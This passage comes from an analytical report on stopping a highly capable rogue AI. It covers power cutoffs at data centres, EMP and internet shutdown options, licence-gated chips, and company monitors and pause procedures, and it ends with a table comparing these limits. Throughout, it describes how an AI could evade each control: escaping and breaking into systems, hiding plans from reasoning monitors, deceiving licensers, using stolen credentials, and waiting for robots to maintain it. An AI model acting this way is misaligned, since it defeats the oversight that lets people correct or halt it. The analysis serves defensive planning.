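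Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Investors would have a strong reason to build robots, because a $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

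Lee thinks all this will take much longer. In the debate with Cotra, Lee gives a median of 50 years until AI can sustain itself, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20. Cotra considers it more likely than not within ten. They disagree mainly about three obstacles:

- **Hands.** Lee doubts that today's robots can handle objects nearly as well as people, because picking something up without crushing it takes fine control and a good sense of touch. Cotra suspects that the software holds robots back more than the hardware does. Binder adds that amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch at all.
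- **Repair.** A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is of little use, however many the factory can make. Lee saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus six years ago and expected them to spread everywhere. They haven't, perhaps because of the cost of maintaining them.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, or the AI to work it out by trial and error.

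Lee is sceptical largely because driverless cars and delivery robots took longer than many people expected. But a much more capable AI might solve some of the engineering problems that delayed them. Binder calculates how quickly an automated economy could grow, and assumes that machines can do the work.

Regulation could slow deployment further. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the view that AI will continue to spread slowly through tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. It cites a company that released an untested update to its chatbot, which praised Hitler and was back in use soon afterwards. This is good evidence that some companies are careless with chatbots, but companies have been more cautious with machines that can crush people. Agility, for example, kept its humanoid robots behind barriers for years.

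Binder allows that some tasks may resist automation, and calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Lee similarly expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. The remaining human work would hardly slow growth, but production would stop without it, so people could keep power over an AI economy long after they had stopped doing most of its work.

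### Cutting the power to data centres

People who wanted to stop a highly capable AI quickly would start by cutting the electricity to its data centre. A power company can open the breakers that supply the site, and if staff switch them by hand and lock them open, no program in the data centre can close them. The data centre then runs on batteries and generators until its diesel runs out, unless somebody goes to the site and shuts those off too. Like a robot's red emergency-stop button, this cutoff works independently of the AI's software. If the power company operates its breakers over a network, the cutoff does depend on software, though not on the AI's own.

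Shutting down data centres works only if people know which ones to switch off. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Some data centres also generate their own power. Most data centres serve hospitals, banks and other customers who would lose service along with the AI, so the official who orders a shutdown has to accept that harm on uncertain evidence.

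If the AI had already spread around the world, the options would be much worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looked for global measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice, and examined the conditions each would need to work.

One way people could try to stop the AI is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics, but a windowless building with metal siding weakens it tenfold. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for an attack. The pulses would also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI.

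Another option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. Its address system relies on 13 root servers, but stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could skip lookups by using numerical addresses. More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables carry the traffic. Disabling the busiest exchanges and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it, but the AI would still be running wherever it already was, and people would have to search for it without the internet.

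Vermeer also considers releasing other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete the rogue AI. The defenders could give such a program entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have only stolen capacity. But the defenders might lose control of the second AI as well.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The study weakens the supply argument less than it may seem to, because it assumes an AI that might already "survive and function without human maintainers". It also deliberately excludes local measures, and Vermeer prefers cutting power to a group of data centres to using a nuclear pulse when people know what to target. The best time to cut power is therefore before the AI has spread, but the evidence against it is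 likely to be weakest then.

### Chips that need a licence

A computer chip could also stop by default. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security for chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Each chip could have a small protected circuit that checks the licence's digital signature and expiry date. If licences last a week and the licensing body stops renewing them, every chip stops within a week, after three and a half days on average.

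Like a wireless emergency stop, such a chip could stop by mistake. Short licences stop an AI sooner, but a fault at the licensing body could then shut down a large part of the world's computing.

The Center acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need much better protection against tampering, and that every country with access to such chips would have to cooperate. Older chips would go on working without a licence. If 1% of the 30 million chips in the earlier example had no licence check, they could still run three million copies of the AI. An AI might also deceive the people who issue the licences, or obtain their signing key. Licensing might not deny an AI all computing power, but it would make it much harder for the AI to gather that power unnoticed.

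### Emergency pauses at AI companies

AI companies can act sooner than governments because they run the models themselves. Axios reports that OpenAI overhauled its procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An AI monitor now reads other models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

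OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, 30 minutes would have been ample time to shut the agent down. That might be too long if an agent were already copying itself, since a one-terabyte model could be copied out in 13 minutes. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases, which would remove the delay but also the person who can recognise a false alarm. A monitor that reads written reasoning will also miss any plan the model does not write down.

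Anthropic has published test results for its own monitoring, and Axios reports the company's claim that the monitor caught 50% of malicious behaviour. In ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor caught eight attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. The 50% seems to count every attack caught at least once, while the average catch rate per trial was between 23% and 47%. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

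Salesforce sells a product that stops an AI agent by blocking the credentials it uses to reach other systems. This should work well for ordinary failures. An agent that had obtained other credentials could keep operating, despite the company's claim that the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it.

The Hugging Face break-in also fits Karnofsky's prediction that early incidents would not lead people to give up AI. The companies improved their monitoring and kept running their models. That is a reasonable response to one incident, but it would also suit an AI that was waiting for robots to take over the upkeep.

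### The limits in the four test cases

The table compares how well each limit works in each case.

| Limit | Single faulty machine | Fleet with a shared fault | Machines seized by hostile people | Machines directed by a highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Reliable but slow, because the battery has to run down first | Reliable but slow, and the stopped machines may block roads | Weak, because a socket or generator is easy to find | Partial, because people can guard chargers, but the AI can switch to other robots and data centres |
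| Ammunition | Weak, because a gun can kill people before it is empty | Weak, because every loaded machine adds to the number of shots | Partial, because the owner can refuse to reload, but the attackers may have their own stock | Partial, because people still do most reloading but may not know whose order they are filling |
| Mechanical linkage | Good, if a driver is present and strong enough to use it | Good with a driver in each vehicle, useless in empty ones | Partial, because it helps a driver resist a hacker but also works for a thief | Partial, because code cannot remove it, but many new machines have no linkage or no driver |
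| Emergency stop | Very good, because it cuts the power even if the software has failed | Weak, because somebody must reach every machine | Weak, because attackers can guard or bypass the button | Partial, because code cannot close an open circuit, but the AI can keep people away or send a helper to reset it |
| Remote stop | Good, if the link and the receiving software still work | Very good if one command reaches every machine, useless if the shared fault is in the link | Mixed, because the owner can disable stolen machines, but a hacker can use the same channel | Weak if the AI controls the receiving software, better with a separate receiver and well-protected keys |
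| Human supply | Too slow to prevent an accident, but the machine stays broken until somebody repairs it | Good over weeks, because the owner can withhold service from every machine | Partial, because attackers can strip some machines for parts to keep others running | Strong for now, because robots cannot run the power and chip industries alone, but only if people realise they should stop |
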